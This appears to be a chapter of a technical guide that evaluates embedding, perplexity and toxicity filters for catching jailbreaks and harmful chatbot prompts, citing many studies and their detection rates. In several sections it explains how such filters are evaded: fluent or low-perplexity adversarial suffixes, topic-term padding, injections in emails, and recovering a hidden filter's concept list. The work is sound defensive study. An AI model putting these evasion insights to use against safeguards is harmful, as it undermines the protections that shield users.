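Small changes in wording can reverse a text's meaning and barely move its embedding. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, give an example from US government regulations, a long sentence about grants for which more funding "may be available". Adding "not" reversed the sentence's meaning but left it closer to the original (cosine similarity 0.98) than adding two words of mild emphasis did (0.96).

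That example covers only one sentence and one embedding model, but the researchers also ran a larger test. They took pairs of neighbouring sentences from the regulations and had a language model rewrite the second sentence, either keeping its meaning or changing it substantially. They then tried to detect the changed pairs by comparing them with the original regulations. A plain cosine lookup, which embedded each pair as a single text, missed 25% of the changed pairs among the cases it decided. Their own method, which embeds each sentence separately and uses the difference between the two embeddings, missed 1.4%. The comparison is rough because each method left about half of the cases undecided, and the undecided cases were not the same for both. It still suggests that the embeddings contained information about the change in meaning that the plain lookup did not use.

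### What cosine similarity measures

Another objection is that the similarity score itself can be arbitrary, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied recommendation models that give each user and item an embedding and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two embeddings.

Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the embedding (2, 1). The user's predicted interest is 3 for the first film and 1 for the second. The films' cosine similarity is 0, so they appear unrelated. If we triple the first number in both films' embeddings and divide the user's first number by three, the predictions stay the same and the model fits the data equally well, but the films' cosine similarity rises to 0.8. If nothing in the training favours one version over the other, the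 similarity is arbitrary.

Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models trained with one common form of regularisation, a penalty on extreme values. With another common form, the similarities were unique, but whether they were the best measure of meaning remained an open question. The researchers expected deep neural networks to have similar or larger problems but did not prove it.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training a model on dot products and then switching to cosine similarity. If training normalises the embeddings to a length of 1, the model generally cannot stretch one axis as in the film example, because that would change the length of most embeddings. Bouhsine lists CLIP, a model that embeds images and text together, and the sentence-transformers family among the models that normalise during training. Normalising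 afterwards does not repair embeddings from a model trained on dot products.

For a safety filter, this makes the embedding model's training the first thing worth checking. The training probably doesn't explain the poor recall on varied requests, since even a well-defined similarity can mostly measure topic. Switching to Euclidean distance won't help either if the embeddings are normalised. Bouhsine shows that cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) is then exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, so both measures pick the same nearest neighbour.

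### Training a classifier on the embeddings

Embeddings may contain signs of harm that a nearest-neighbour lookup misses but a trained classifier could find. Galinkin and Sablotny, both at Nvidia, tested this idea in 2024. They collected 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks, and compared several classifiers with a lookup. The lookup stored harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks, so a new prompt could pass because its nearest neighbour was harmless.

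With the same embeddings, a neural network classifier did only slightly better than the lookup, catching 86.9% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 2.4%, compared with 88.0% at 3.1%. The researchers' preferred classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on different embeddings, caught 78.1% at 0.9%. In the million-prompt example, it would raise about 22,000 fewer false alarms a day than the lookup but miss about 500 more harmful prompts. That is an improvement if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, though a stricter threshold for the lookup might also have prevented some of those false alarms.

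The random forest's performance varied widely across other datasets. It caught 95.7% of the attacks in JailbreakHub at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, but JailbreakHub comes from the same research as most of the training data. On ToxicChat, which mixes jailbreaks with other undesirable prompts, it caught only 18.7%. A random forest using different embeddings caught 70.3% on ToxicChat, at a false-positive rate of 4.6%. The researchers thought that ToxicChat's labels slightly overcounted jailbreaks, but this could not explain the low recall.

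PromptGuard, a classifier Meta trained for this purpose, did better on ToxicChat, with 81.3% recall and a 2.0% false-positive rate, but it flagged 51% of the harmless prompts on JailbreakHub. Every tool in this comparison is at least two years old, so the exact rates matter less than how much they varied between datasets.

The reply is therefore partly right. A classifier can get more out of embeddings than a lookup does, at least on prompts like those in its training data. But a classifier trained on examples labelled under the product's own policy is already a purpose-built filter that takes embeddings as input, so its success would be an argument for labelling data.

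### Admitting only prompts on the right topic

A chatbot with a narrow job can instead use similarity to refuse any prompt that is too far from its subject. The developer then needs examples of legitimate questions rather than attacks. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, March 2026) tested two versions of such a filter for a Japanese chatbot on export controls. One averaged the embeddings of 86 legitimate questions and refused any prompt too far from this average, called the centroid. The other was a support vector machine, a classifier that learned a boundary between the legitimate questions and 86 unrelated or unsafe ones.

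The researchers added export-control terms to 336 prompts that the gate should refuse, to imitate people who disguise unrelated requests. With the strongest embedding model, the trained classifier refused 98% of them after one added term but 51% after five. The centroid gate refused at least 98.5% throughout. The researchers conclude that the centroid is more robust because it measures distance from the core of the subject, while added terms can push a prompt across the classifier's learned boundary.

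Results from the other embedding models don't support that conclusion. With four of the five models, the centroid gate refused fewer prompts than the classifier at every number of added terms. With one of those four, it refused only 9% after five terms. The study also reports no false-refusal rate. A gate that refused everything would score 100% on this test, so the near-perfect result isn't evidence that the gate was usable. The study does show that a trained classifier can also fail badly when people add words from the permitted subject, and that developers have to test the exact combination of embedding model and rule. A topic gate also lets through harmful questions about the permitted subject, which for export controls could be the most dangerous ones.

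### Comparing a prompt with a clean version of itself

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, compare a suspicious email with a clean version of the same email instead of with a list of known attacks. They measure the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which they call drift. If the email contains an injection, removing it should change the embedding a lot. On 51,603 pairs, half of them containing an injection, their method had a recall of 82% to 95% and a false-positive rate of 1.7% to 5.5%, depending on the embedding model.

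These results are much better than those of a plain lookup on varied requests, but the method also needs labelled training data and a clean version of every email it checks. The researchers used a language model to write the clean versions, and a live system would need a similar source. That removes much of the saving in computation, and a language model that can reliably find and delete an injection could simply flag it. The researchers call the method "zero-shot", which normally means that it needs no training examples for the task, but they fine-tuned each embedding model on labelled pairs from the same email dataset that they used for testing.

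The test may also overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. In some of the published examples, the clean version is far shorter than the attack, so part of the drift may reflect how much text the language model deleted. The procedure for setting the threshold is designed to flag about half of all pairs, which suits a test set in which half the pairs contain attacks. A mailbox in which one email in 200 is an attack would need a different procedure. The researchers plan to test the method on data other than emails.

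### The original Stable Diffusion filter

The embedding filter that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator Stability AI released in 2022, had many of the same weaknesses. It used CLIP, which places images near matching captions, so it could compare a generated image with the embeddings of words. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the filter's code that it compared each image with 17 fixed concepts, each with its own threshold, and blacked out the image if any similarity exceeded its threshold. If an image resembled one of three further "special care" concepts, the filter lowered those thresholds.

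The developers had published the embeddings of these concepts but not the words, later explaining that they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. The researchers embedded a long list of candidate words and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. Publishing embeddings instead of words is therefore a poor way to keep a reference list secret, at least when the items are short and easy to guess.

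All 17 concepts were sexual, and the special care concepts described children. Nothing on the list concerned violence, and the researchers found that the filter did not stop violent images at all, including those of children. Because the filter had no documentation, a developer who installed it as a general safety filter could not have looked this up.

The filter also missed some of the content it was meant to catch. An embedding summarises a whole image, so explicit content that fills only part of a detailed scene has less influence on the score. One request for such a scene produced explicit images that passed the filter about half the time. The researchers suggested dividing each image into parts and checking them separately. For long prompts, the equivalent would be to embed each passage separately, although more comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm.

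CLIP had also learned unintended associations. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. When the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. They did not search for such cases systematically, so the example is weak evidence of the overall false-positive rate, but it shows that an embedding filter can treat one person differently for reasons that are not in the policy.

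Newer image models depend less on a filter of this kind. Before releasing its FLUX.2 klein models in January 2026, Black Forest Labs fine-tuned them for safety and commissioned outside tests of whether they would generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The company also supplies input and output filters for sexual material and protected content, and its non-commercial licence for the larger models requires filtering or manual review. Safety training matters more here than in a hosted service because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filter.

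## Using perplexity to block unnatural text

Unlike an embedding filter, a perplexity filter needs no list of known attacks. It blocks text that a language model predicts badly, so it can catch new machine-made strings if they are gibberish. But handwritten jailbreaks don't need to be gibberish, and newer attack programs can also produce readable text.

### How the score works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a token with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 3,000 has about 8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. For a text x of t tokens:

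**PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))**

A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had chosen among 20 equally likely tokens at each position.

Suppose a prompt has 200 ordinary tokens that average 3 nats, followed by a 20-token adversarial suffix that averages 8. The suffix alone has a perplexity of about 2,980. The whole prompt totals 760 nats over 220 tokens, or about 3.45 per token, so its perplexity is only about 32, compared with 20 without the suffix. Plenty of harmless prompts have a perplexity of 32, so a threshold low enough to catch this prompt would block them too.

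A windowed filter therefore splits the prompt into short stretches, computes the perplexity of each, and uses the highest as its score. Long windows can dilute the suffix with ordinary text. In the example, a 20-token window that starts ten tokens before the suffix averages 5.5 nats, a perplexity of only 245. Shorter windows include less ordinary text, but a single rare name or typing error can dominate the score. Jain and colleagues tried several lengths and found that ten tokens worked best on average.

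The windowed score is a maximum, like the embedding filter's score, so a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to exceed the threshold by accident. For the same reason, a threshold chosen for whole prompts is usually too low for windows.

### The first filters

The suffixes that prompted this defence came from a program called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It repeatedly replaced tokens in a suffix to make a harmful answer more likely, and its objective did not reward readable text.

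In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 GCG prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. They also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts and found that some had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. Many of these harmless prompts were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

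To reduce the false alarms, they trained a classifier on two numbers, a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. It caught 355 of the 359 optimised suffixes in the test data. The published scores imply that it raised no more than about two false alarms on some 26,000 harmless test prompts, while a perplexity threshold of 1,000 alone raised between 20 and 90. Both rates are low, but the harmless test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the rates are weak evidence about other traffic. The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test data.

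Jain and colleagues' filters also stopped practically every GCG suffix, but they raised far more false alarms than Alon and Kamfonas's. On ordinary instructions from a public benchmark, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on which language model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues probably had more false alarms mostly because their threshold only had to let plain harmful requests pass.

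In the million-prompt example, a rate of 8.9% means about 88,000 false alarms a day. Jain and colleagues considered that rate too high for a filter that blocks prompts. They thought the score could still help choose which prompts to send to other defences, or serve as one sign among several that a user is malicious.

### How prompt length shapes the score

Alon and Kamfonas noticed that longer attack prompts had lower perplexity, and that the points fell along a straight line when they plotted length against perplexity on logarithmic scales. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, reproduces their measurements and argues that the line results from averaging. Each attack consists of a readable request with low perplexity and a suffix of fairly constant length with very high perplexity, so the suffix counts for less of the average when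 the request is longer.

The post tests this explanation with a simple simulation. It combines requests (about 14.5 tokens, perplexity 10) with suffixes (about 28 tokens, perplexity 25,000) and averages their log perplexities, weighted by length. The simulated points almost coincide with the real ones. The simulation assumes that the request does not affect how well the model predicts the suffix, which the post acknowledges is a big assumption.

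With those averages, a prompt has a perplexity of about 1,700. The perplexity falls to 1,000 if the request grows to 20 tokens, and to 26 at 200 tokens. So the finding that nearly 90% of attacks score above 1,000 depended on the short requests in the test. The post also covers attack prompts of up to almost 2,000 tokens, and reports that prompts with and without a suffix became hard to tell apart as they approached 1,000 tokens.

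The same arithmetic explains why adding length helped the classifier. A harmless four-token prompt that averages 9 nats per token has a perplexity of about 8,100, but its total surprisal is only 36 nats. The suffix in the earlier example adds 160 nats. A classifier that also uses length can separate the two, whereas a perplexity threshold would block the harmless prompt before the attack. Length is much less useful for long prompts, because ordinary variation in 200 tokens of prose can easily add as much surprisal as the suffix.

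For long prompts, examining the tokens individually makes more sense. The post suggests comparing each token's surprisal with the entropy at that point, which is the average surprisal expected if the model's probabilities are right. Entropy is high where many continuations are plausible, such as at the start of a sentence, and low in the middle of a stock phrase. The proposed score is the surprisal minus the entropy, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It was around −0.2 for tokens in the requests and 0.5 for tokens in the suffixes. The separation is promising, but the post does not measure how often harmless code or foreign-language text would score as high as a suffix.

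### NVIDIA's default threshold

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library of safety filters, offers this filter as a setting. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the library uses a larger version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a prompt separately, and blocks the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that this default threshold catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

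NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the first of these figures is not a test result. In any set of 50 different numbers, 49 are at least as high as the second-lowest, so the filter would have caught 49 of 50 whatever the attacks were. The sample supports an estimate only for new prompts from the same attack program. On average, about 4% of them should fall below the threshold, though the share could plausibly be as high as 9%.

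The harmless prompts played no part in choosing the threshold, so the false-positive rate is a real measurement. It is probably low in part because the check skips any text of 20 words or fewer, and short prompts were a large source of false alarms for Alon and Kamfonas. At 0.04%, the example product would have about 400 false alarms a day. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the filter is worthwhile when it stops more than 20 attacks a day that would otherwise have succeeded.

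NVIDIA warns that the perplexity check is only for English and will give "significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code". It gives no false positive rate for either, so a developer whose users paste code or write in several languages has to measure the rate before switching the filter on.

The library's second perplexity rule targets text that is long and easy to predict, because handwritten jailbreaks are often long, fluent scripts. It divides the length of a prompt by its perplexity and blocks the prompt if the result is above 89.79. This rule catches 31% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and flags 7.4% of the harmless prompts. At the same rates, it would catch about 1,560 harmful prompts a day on the example product and raise 74,000 false alarms, a precision of 2%. NVIDIA found that some of the apparent false alarms were mislabelled, and that many others resembled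 the instructions developers write for their own models. Still, the library's first rule blocks text that is hard to predict, so the two rules together are a good reason not to treat perplexity as a measure of danger.

If the server that computes the scores is down, NeMo Guardrails lets every prompt through and returns no error to the application, so somebody has to monitor the server. The filter is also much slower without a graphics processor. In NVIDIA's tests with prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the recommended kind of setup took 115 milliseconds on average with one and about two seconds without.

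### Fluent jailbreaks

Perplexity detection still fails on handwritten jailbreaks, as Alon and Kamfonas found in 2023. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including role-play scripts and hypothetical scenarios. They tried these on six open models with a perplexity detector that used ten-token windows, at five thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks.

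The evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests, because each prompt appears 30 times and a prompt that isn't flagged at the lowest threshold can't be flagged at the four higher ones. With no detections among 100 different prompts, one can conclude only that recall on similar prompts is probably below 3%. The audit also didn't run the detector on gibberish suffixes or harmless traffic. A broken detector would have given the same result, so testing a few known suffixes would have been a useful check. But the finding agrees with the earlier one and with the LessWrong post, which puts most handwritten jailbreaks at perplexities between 20 and 60, about the same as ordinary prose.

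The audit also shows that attack success rates can be misleading. Without any defence, 24% of the jailbreaks worked on Microsoft's Phi-4, compared with 11% in the perplexity test. The detector had blocked nothing, so the drop must come from variation between runs or some other difference in the procedure. A developer who looked only at attack success would have credited the filter with stopping more than half of the jailbreaks that worked without it.

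Machine-made attacks have also become harder to detect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested suffixes from GCG and four newer programs, several of which search for text that is both effective and readable. For each of six open models, they combined 1,012 attacks with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have about the same perplexities as the readable attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing. Matching the prompts this way roughly guarantees that result, so the AUC does not measure how well perplexity would perform on ordinary traffic. The matching does allow a fair test of whether other features of the text reveal an attack.

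Scoring the text in windows recovered a good part of the signal. With the best window length for each model, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.91, but that length ranged from one to 15 tokens. Windows of 20 tokens did worse because they averaged the suffix with the ordinary text around it.

The researchers' own detector adds up small deviations instead of looking for one large one. It first measures the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model, to learn what is normal. For each token t of the user's prompt, it then computes Z(t), which is how far the entropy lies above that baseline, in units of its usual spread. A running total adds these values and never drops below zero:

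**W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + Z(t))**

The detector raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. If the entropy stays half a unit above the baseline throughout a 40-token suffix, W rises by 20, even though no single token looks unusual. In ordinary text, values above and below the baseline should largely cancel out.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared the methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. When half of the prompts are attacks, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, and whole-prompt perplexity did no better. The best windows reached 0.74 to 0.83, and the new detector reached 0.77 to 0.85.

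The improvement came from the running total rather than from entropy. When the researchers applied the same running total to surprisal, from which perplexity is calculated, F1 on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Single-token windows scored 0.73 with surprisal and 0.70 with entropy. A developer who already has a perplexity filter could therefore get most of the benefit by accumulating surprisal over the prompt.

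Alshaalan and Rodrigues also set the threshold on some attack programs and tested it on another. With the main settings, the new detector no longer led, and its average F1 of 0.45 to 0.49 was slightly below that of the best windows. Part of the drop from the earlier scores came from the test itself, which had far fewer attacks for the same number of harmless prompts. But a developer cannot count on the detector to beat a simple window against an attack program created after they chose the threshold.

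False alarms are also a problem. At the threshold with the best F1 on the same Llama 2 model, about one alarm in five came from a harmless prompt. The test used equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, so the detector wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless ones. Those prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic might be lower, but these results don't justify using the detector to block users.

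### What the filter costs an attacker

A perplexity filter can be useful even if some attacks get past it, because it limits which strings an attack program can use. Jain and colleagues tested this by adding low perplexity to the objective of GCG, one such program. Almost all the resulting prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. When they gave low perplexity more weight, the attacks worked no better than plain harmful requests. At the suffix length that worked best for the attacker, 52% of attacks succeeded against the model and 32% passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% could have done both.

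These figures measure what one program could do in 2023. The newer programs handle the two goals much better, as shown by the overlap in perplexity between their attacks and ordinary prompts. But requiring readability still forces a program to reject many strings that would otherwise have worked.

A perplexity limit can also serve as a threat model, which defines the attacks a defence must withstand. Jailbreak studies measure an attacker's effort in different ways, such as the number of queries, the running time or the length of the prompt, so their attacks are hard to compare. Under a common perplexity limit, an attack counts only if its prompt is fluent enough to stay within the limit.

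An n-gram model is a convenient way to set such a limit. It estimates a token's probability by counting how often that token follows the one or few tokens before it in a large collection of text, and the same formula then turns these probabilities into perplexity. The counts don't depend on the chatbot under attack, so the same limit applies to every model. Anyone can also look up which rare combination of tokens raised the score. Scoring takes only a few lookups per token, so a tester can check the huge number of candidate strings that an attack program produces.

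The argument for keeping the limit in a real product is that attacks should take more work and succeed less often, even if the attacker knows about it. The program needs more attempts to find a string that works, and for some requests it will find none within its budget. The limit protects against people who run such programs, but not against someone who copies a fluent jailbreak from a forum, because that person doesn't have to search for one.

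### Where the filter is worth using

The filter makes most sense as a narrow check for machine-generated gibberish in a product whose users mostly write ordinary prose in one language. An English customer-service chatbot is a good candidate, but a coding assistant is a poor one because its users constantly paste error logs and code.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity in this narrow way. The system looks for product listings and web pages that sellers have written to manipulate a language model's rankings. A language model checks whether each text is written to persuade, and this check accounts for almost all detections of fluent attacks. A perplexity filter with ten-token windows looks only for unnatural strings, which contain no persuasion for the language model to detect.

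The threshold in that system is 20,000, about eleven times NVIDIA's default and twenty times the best threshold Alon and Kamfonas found, although all three used versions of GPT-2. It is higher partly because the score is the maximum over many short windows, and probably also because product listings are full of brand names and part numbers, which a language model predicts badly. Yu and colleagues chose the threshold using their own validation data, and report that the filter fails on unnatural strings when the threshold comes from another domain.

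A developer therefore has to set the threshold on the product's own traffic, using the same model and window length as the filter. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the developer can score 10,000 ordinary prompts and choose the value that only ten of them exceed. The developer should read those ten, because if they are all pasted code or all in Portuguese, one group of users will get nearly all the false alarms. In that case, the filter needs a separate threshold for such text or should skip it. The developer can then test the filter on a few known adversarial suffixes, some of them attached to long requests, to check whether it still catches any at that threshold.

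The response to a flag can be mild, such as sending the prompt to a slower, more accurate filter. If the product runs its own language model, that model already computes the probabilities needed for perplexity, so the score requires almost no extra computation. A low perplexity should never exempt a prompt from other checks.

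## Using toxicity classifiers to block harmful requests

One advantage of toxicity classifiers over embedding and perplexity filters is that they are trained on people's judgements of text. But those people judged whether a comment would spoil a conversation, and a dangerous request to a chatbot can be polite. Perspective API, the best-documented toxicity classifier, missed almost all the toxic prompts in a test on real chatbot traffic.

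### How Perspective learned to score comments

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting with women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. Jigsaw's researchers concluded that abuse drives people out of online discussions, and they set out to detect comments that do this. They collected comments from sources such as Wikipedia's discussion pages, then paid crowd workers to rate them. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it.

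Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while the workers could call a comment toxic for either reason. The link between rudeness and leaving is also uncertain. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on those feeds.

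Jigsaw trained the classifier to predict, from a comment's text alone, the fraction of raters who called it toxic. For example, a comment that 6 of 10 raters call toxic gets a label of 0.6, according to ModsysML's *Google*, a third party's copy of notes from Perspective's documentation. By 2022 the classifier had 38 million labelled records to learn from, most of them in English, according to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022). The version in that paper processed text as individual bytes instead of whole words, which helped it with misspellings and emojis.

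In the same notes, a score of 0.9 means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic. This can't hold on an ordinary site, because the scale is based on data in which half the comments are toxic. Suppose that 90% of the comments with a score of 0.9 in such data are toxic. The score is then nine times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. On a site where 7% of comments are toxic, only about 40% of the comments with that score would be toxic.

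Like Gemini's safety ratings, the toxicity score doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that every reader recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that only half notice.

### Polite dangerous requests and rude harmless ones

Suppose one user greets a chatbot, asks how to produce a poisonous gas at home, and thanks it in advance. Another swears at the chatbot after its third failed attempt to fix a spreadsheet formula. A toxicity classifier will probably give the second message the higher score, so any threshold low enough to block the first message would also block the second.

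Perspective's other scores don't help much. They cover severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language, but not weapons, hacking or fraud. The severe toxicity score does reduce false alarms from swearing. For example, Discourse, which makes forum software, describes an affectionate message with a swear word in it, which the standard score flags but the severe one doesn't. However, the severe toxicity score misses even more than the standard one. *Watch Your Language* (2023) found that on ordinary online comments, the severe toxicity score could reach 96% precision at high thresholds, but with only 2% recall. It also found that general language models were better than Perspective at finding toxic comments by almost every measure.

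People also talk to chatbots differently than they talk to each other. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) studied 6,837 messages to three older chatbots. The chatbot was the target of 92% of the abuse, and more than half of the abusive messages contained sexism or sexual harassment. Even expert annotators disagreed about whether common expressions of frustration were abusive. A developer has to decide in the policy whether insulting the chatbot is a reason to block a request. Otherwise, whether the request is blocked will depend on how the toxicity classifier happens to score insults.

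Around 2024, Google's guidance for developers of generative AI listed Perspective among the tools for filtering prompts and outputs, though it advised developers to check how well any ready-made classifier fits their own policy. However, Perspective's own documentation advised against automated moderation of this kind when it involves blocking prompts without human review.

### The ToxicChat test

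The clearest test of this mismatch comes from *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 10,166 prompts that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. About 7% of the prompts are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks. Four of the researchers labelled the prompts, using definitions from earlier work on offensive language.

At the recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective had a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 2.7%. These percentages are consistent with 11 flags, 10 of them correct, in a test with roughly 365 toxic prompts. Perspective caught one of about 86 jailbreaks. The 2023 version of OpenAI's moderation tool had a higher recall, but still only 11.7%.

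The high precision is weak evidence that Perspective's flags can be trusted, partly because it is based on only 11 flags. Precision also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, which was much higher in this test than in most products. The one false alarm in the test implies a false-positive rate of at most about 0.04%. In the example of one million prompts a day, 5,000 of them harmful, Perspective would catch 135 harmful prompts and might raise up to 400 false alarms. With 400 false alarms, its precision would be about 25%.

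Lin and colleagues compare classifiers mainly by their F1 score:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. The ordinary average of 90.9% and 2.7% is about 47%, but Perspective's F1 was 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 doesn't count the harmless prompts that a filter correctly passes. A filter that flagged every prompt in this test would be unusable, but its F1 would be at least 13, higher than Perspective's.

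Perspective's scores did help identify non-toxic chatbot prompts. Before labelling, Lin and colleagues set aside prompts that scored below about 0.04, which they treated as non-toxic. This removed 61% of the first 7,599 prompts, and in a trial it wrongly removed only 1 of 48 toxic ones. Blocking every prompt above this threshold would block about a third of harmless prompts, which is far too many. But a developer could use the score to choose which prompts to send to a more accurate filter. This would only suit a search for offensive language, because a polite but dangerous request could easily score below 0.04 and never reach the second filter.

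Because of the pre-screening, Perspective's true recall may be slightly lower than 2.7%. Lin and colleagues say they measured performance on hand-labelled prompts, so a toxic prompt that Perspective scored near zero would not count against it. More importantly, the screening and the definition of toxicity both favour openly offensive prompts. ToxicChat is therefore a fairly easy test for a toxicity classifier, and a poor guide to how many polite but dangerous requests any filter would catch.

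### Training the same model on different data

Perspective could have failed because its model was weak or because its training data was unsuitable. To separate the two explanations, Lin and colleagues took one small language model, RoBERTa-base, and trained copies of it on different datasets with the same settings. They then tested every copy on ToxicChat and averaged the results over five runs:

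| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 | 4.7% |
| Six earlier datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 | 5.1% |
| Abuse of chatbots (ConvAbuse) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| ToxicChat prompts | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 | 83.5% |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences must come from the data. The ConvAbuse result suggests that training on examples of people talking to machines helps, even when the machines are much older. Combining all six earlier datasets worked less well than using ConvAbuse alone, so the extra data did not make up for coming from less relevant sources.

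The model in the last row was trained and tested on prompts from the same chatbot and the same two weeks, all labelled by the same four researchers. It could therefore have learned their labelling habits as well as the nature of chatbot prompts. On prompts from another product, the gap between 28.4 and 72.1 would probably be smaller. But labelling habits alone can't easily explain such a large gap, or the rise in jailbreak recall from 4.7% to 83.5%.

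### What later tests found

Perspective did better in later tests on ToxicChat, but it still missed about 85% of the toxic prompts. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a precision of 61.4% and a recall of 14.8%. These figures seem to come from *GradSafe* (2024), which counted a prompt as unsafe if its score exceeded 0.5. That threshold is lower than the earlier one, which probably explains most of the improvement.

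In the same tests, the original Llama Guard had an F1 of 51.7, more than twice Perspective's 23.8. But newer guard models don't always score higher. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports an F1 of 30 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 and 26 for Llama Guard 4.

F1 scores on ToxicChat are useful for comparing filters within one study, but scores from different studies may not be comparable, because ToxicChat labels toxicity and jailbreaks separately and testers have to decide how to combine the labels. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) counts a prompt as harmful if it has either label. In some of the cases where *CourtGuard* (2026) disagreed with ToxicChat's labels, the chatbot had refused a jailbreak, so the prompt was harmful but the exchange as a whole was not. Other cases involved sexual content that one policy allows and another forbids.

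Toxicity classifiers also miss harmful content when they check the model's answers instead of the prompts, because a chatbot can give dangerous instructions in a friendly tone. *ShieldLM* (2024) tested Perspective on chatbot responses from four datasets. Perspective's F1 for unsafe responses was between 14 and 35, and its accuracy was between 45% and 60%.

Perspective did better when the target was rudeness. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) used it on replies from chatbots built for casual conversation, and three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. Perspective found 64% of the toxic replies, and 53% of the replies it flagged were toxic. A developer who wants to stop a customer-service chatbot from insulting people could reasonably start with such a classifier and add a separate filter for dangerous requests.

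### Missing context

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found several other recurring failures. Many come from scoring each text in isolation. Perspective gives the same words the same score whether a bully writes them or a victim quotes them. It tends to flag replies that argue against hate speech, as well as slurs that a group has reclaimed. It often misses hateful remarks that take background knowledge to recognise.

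Long texts cause a less obvious problem. According to a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that was not in its published documentation. That is enough for most comments, but it covers only the opening of a long prompt or web page. A developer who used Perspective to clean training data may have kept or removed whole documents based only on their first paragraph.

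*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) raises a broader doubt about using Perspective on text that differs from online comments in length, topic or style. One company found that the books in its training data had a higher average toxicity score than its news and Wikipedia text. The higher score doesn't show that the books were more harmful, since novels contain swearing and quarrels, and Perspective was trained on online comments.

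### Identity terms, dialects and languages

In Jigsaw's early evaluations, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* attributes such errors to the training data, in which most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. Although the labels were accurate, the classifier learned to treat identity terms as evidence of abuse.

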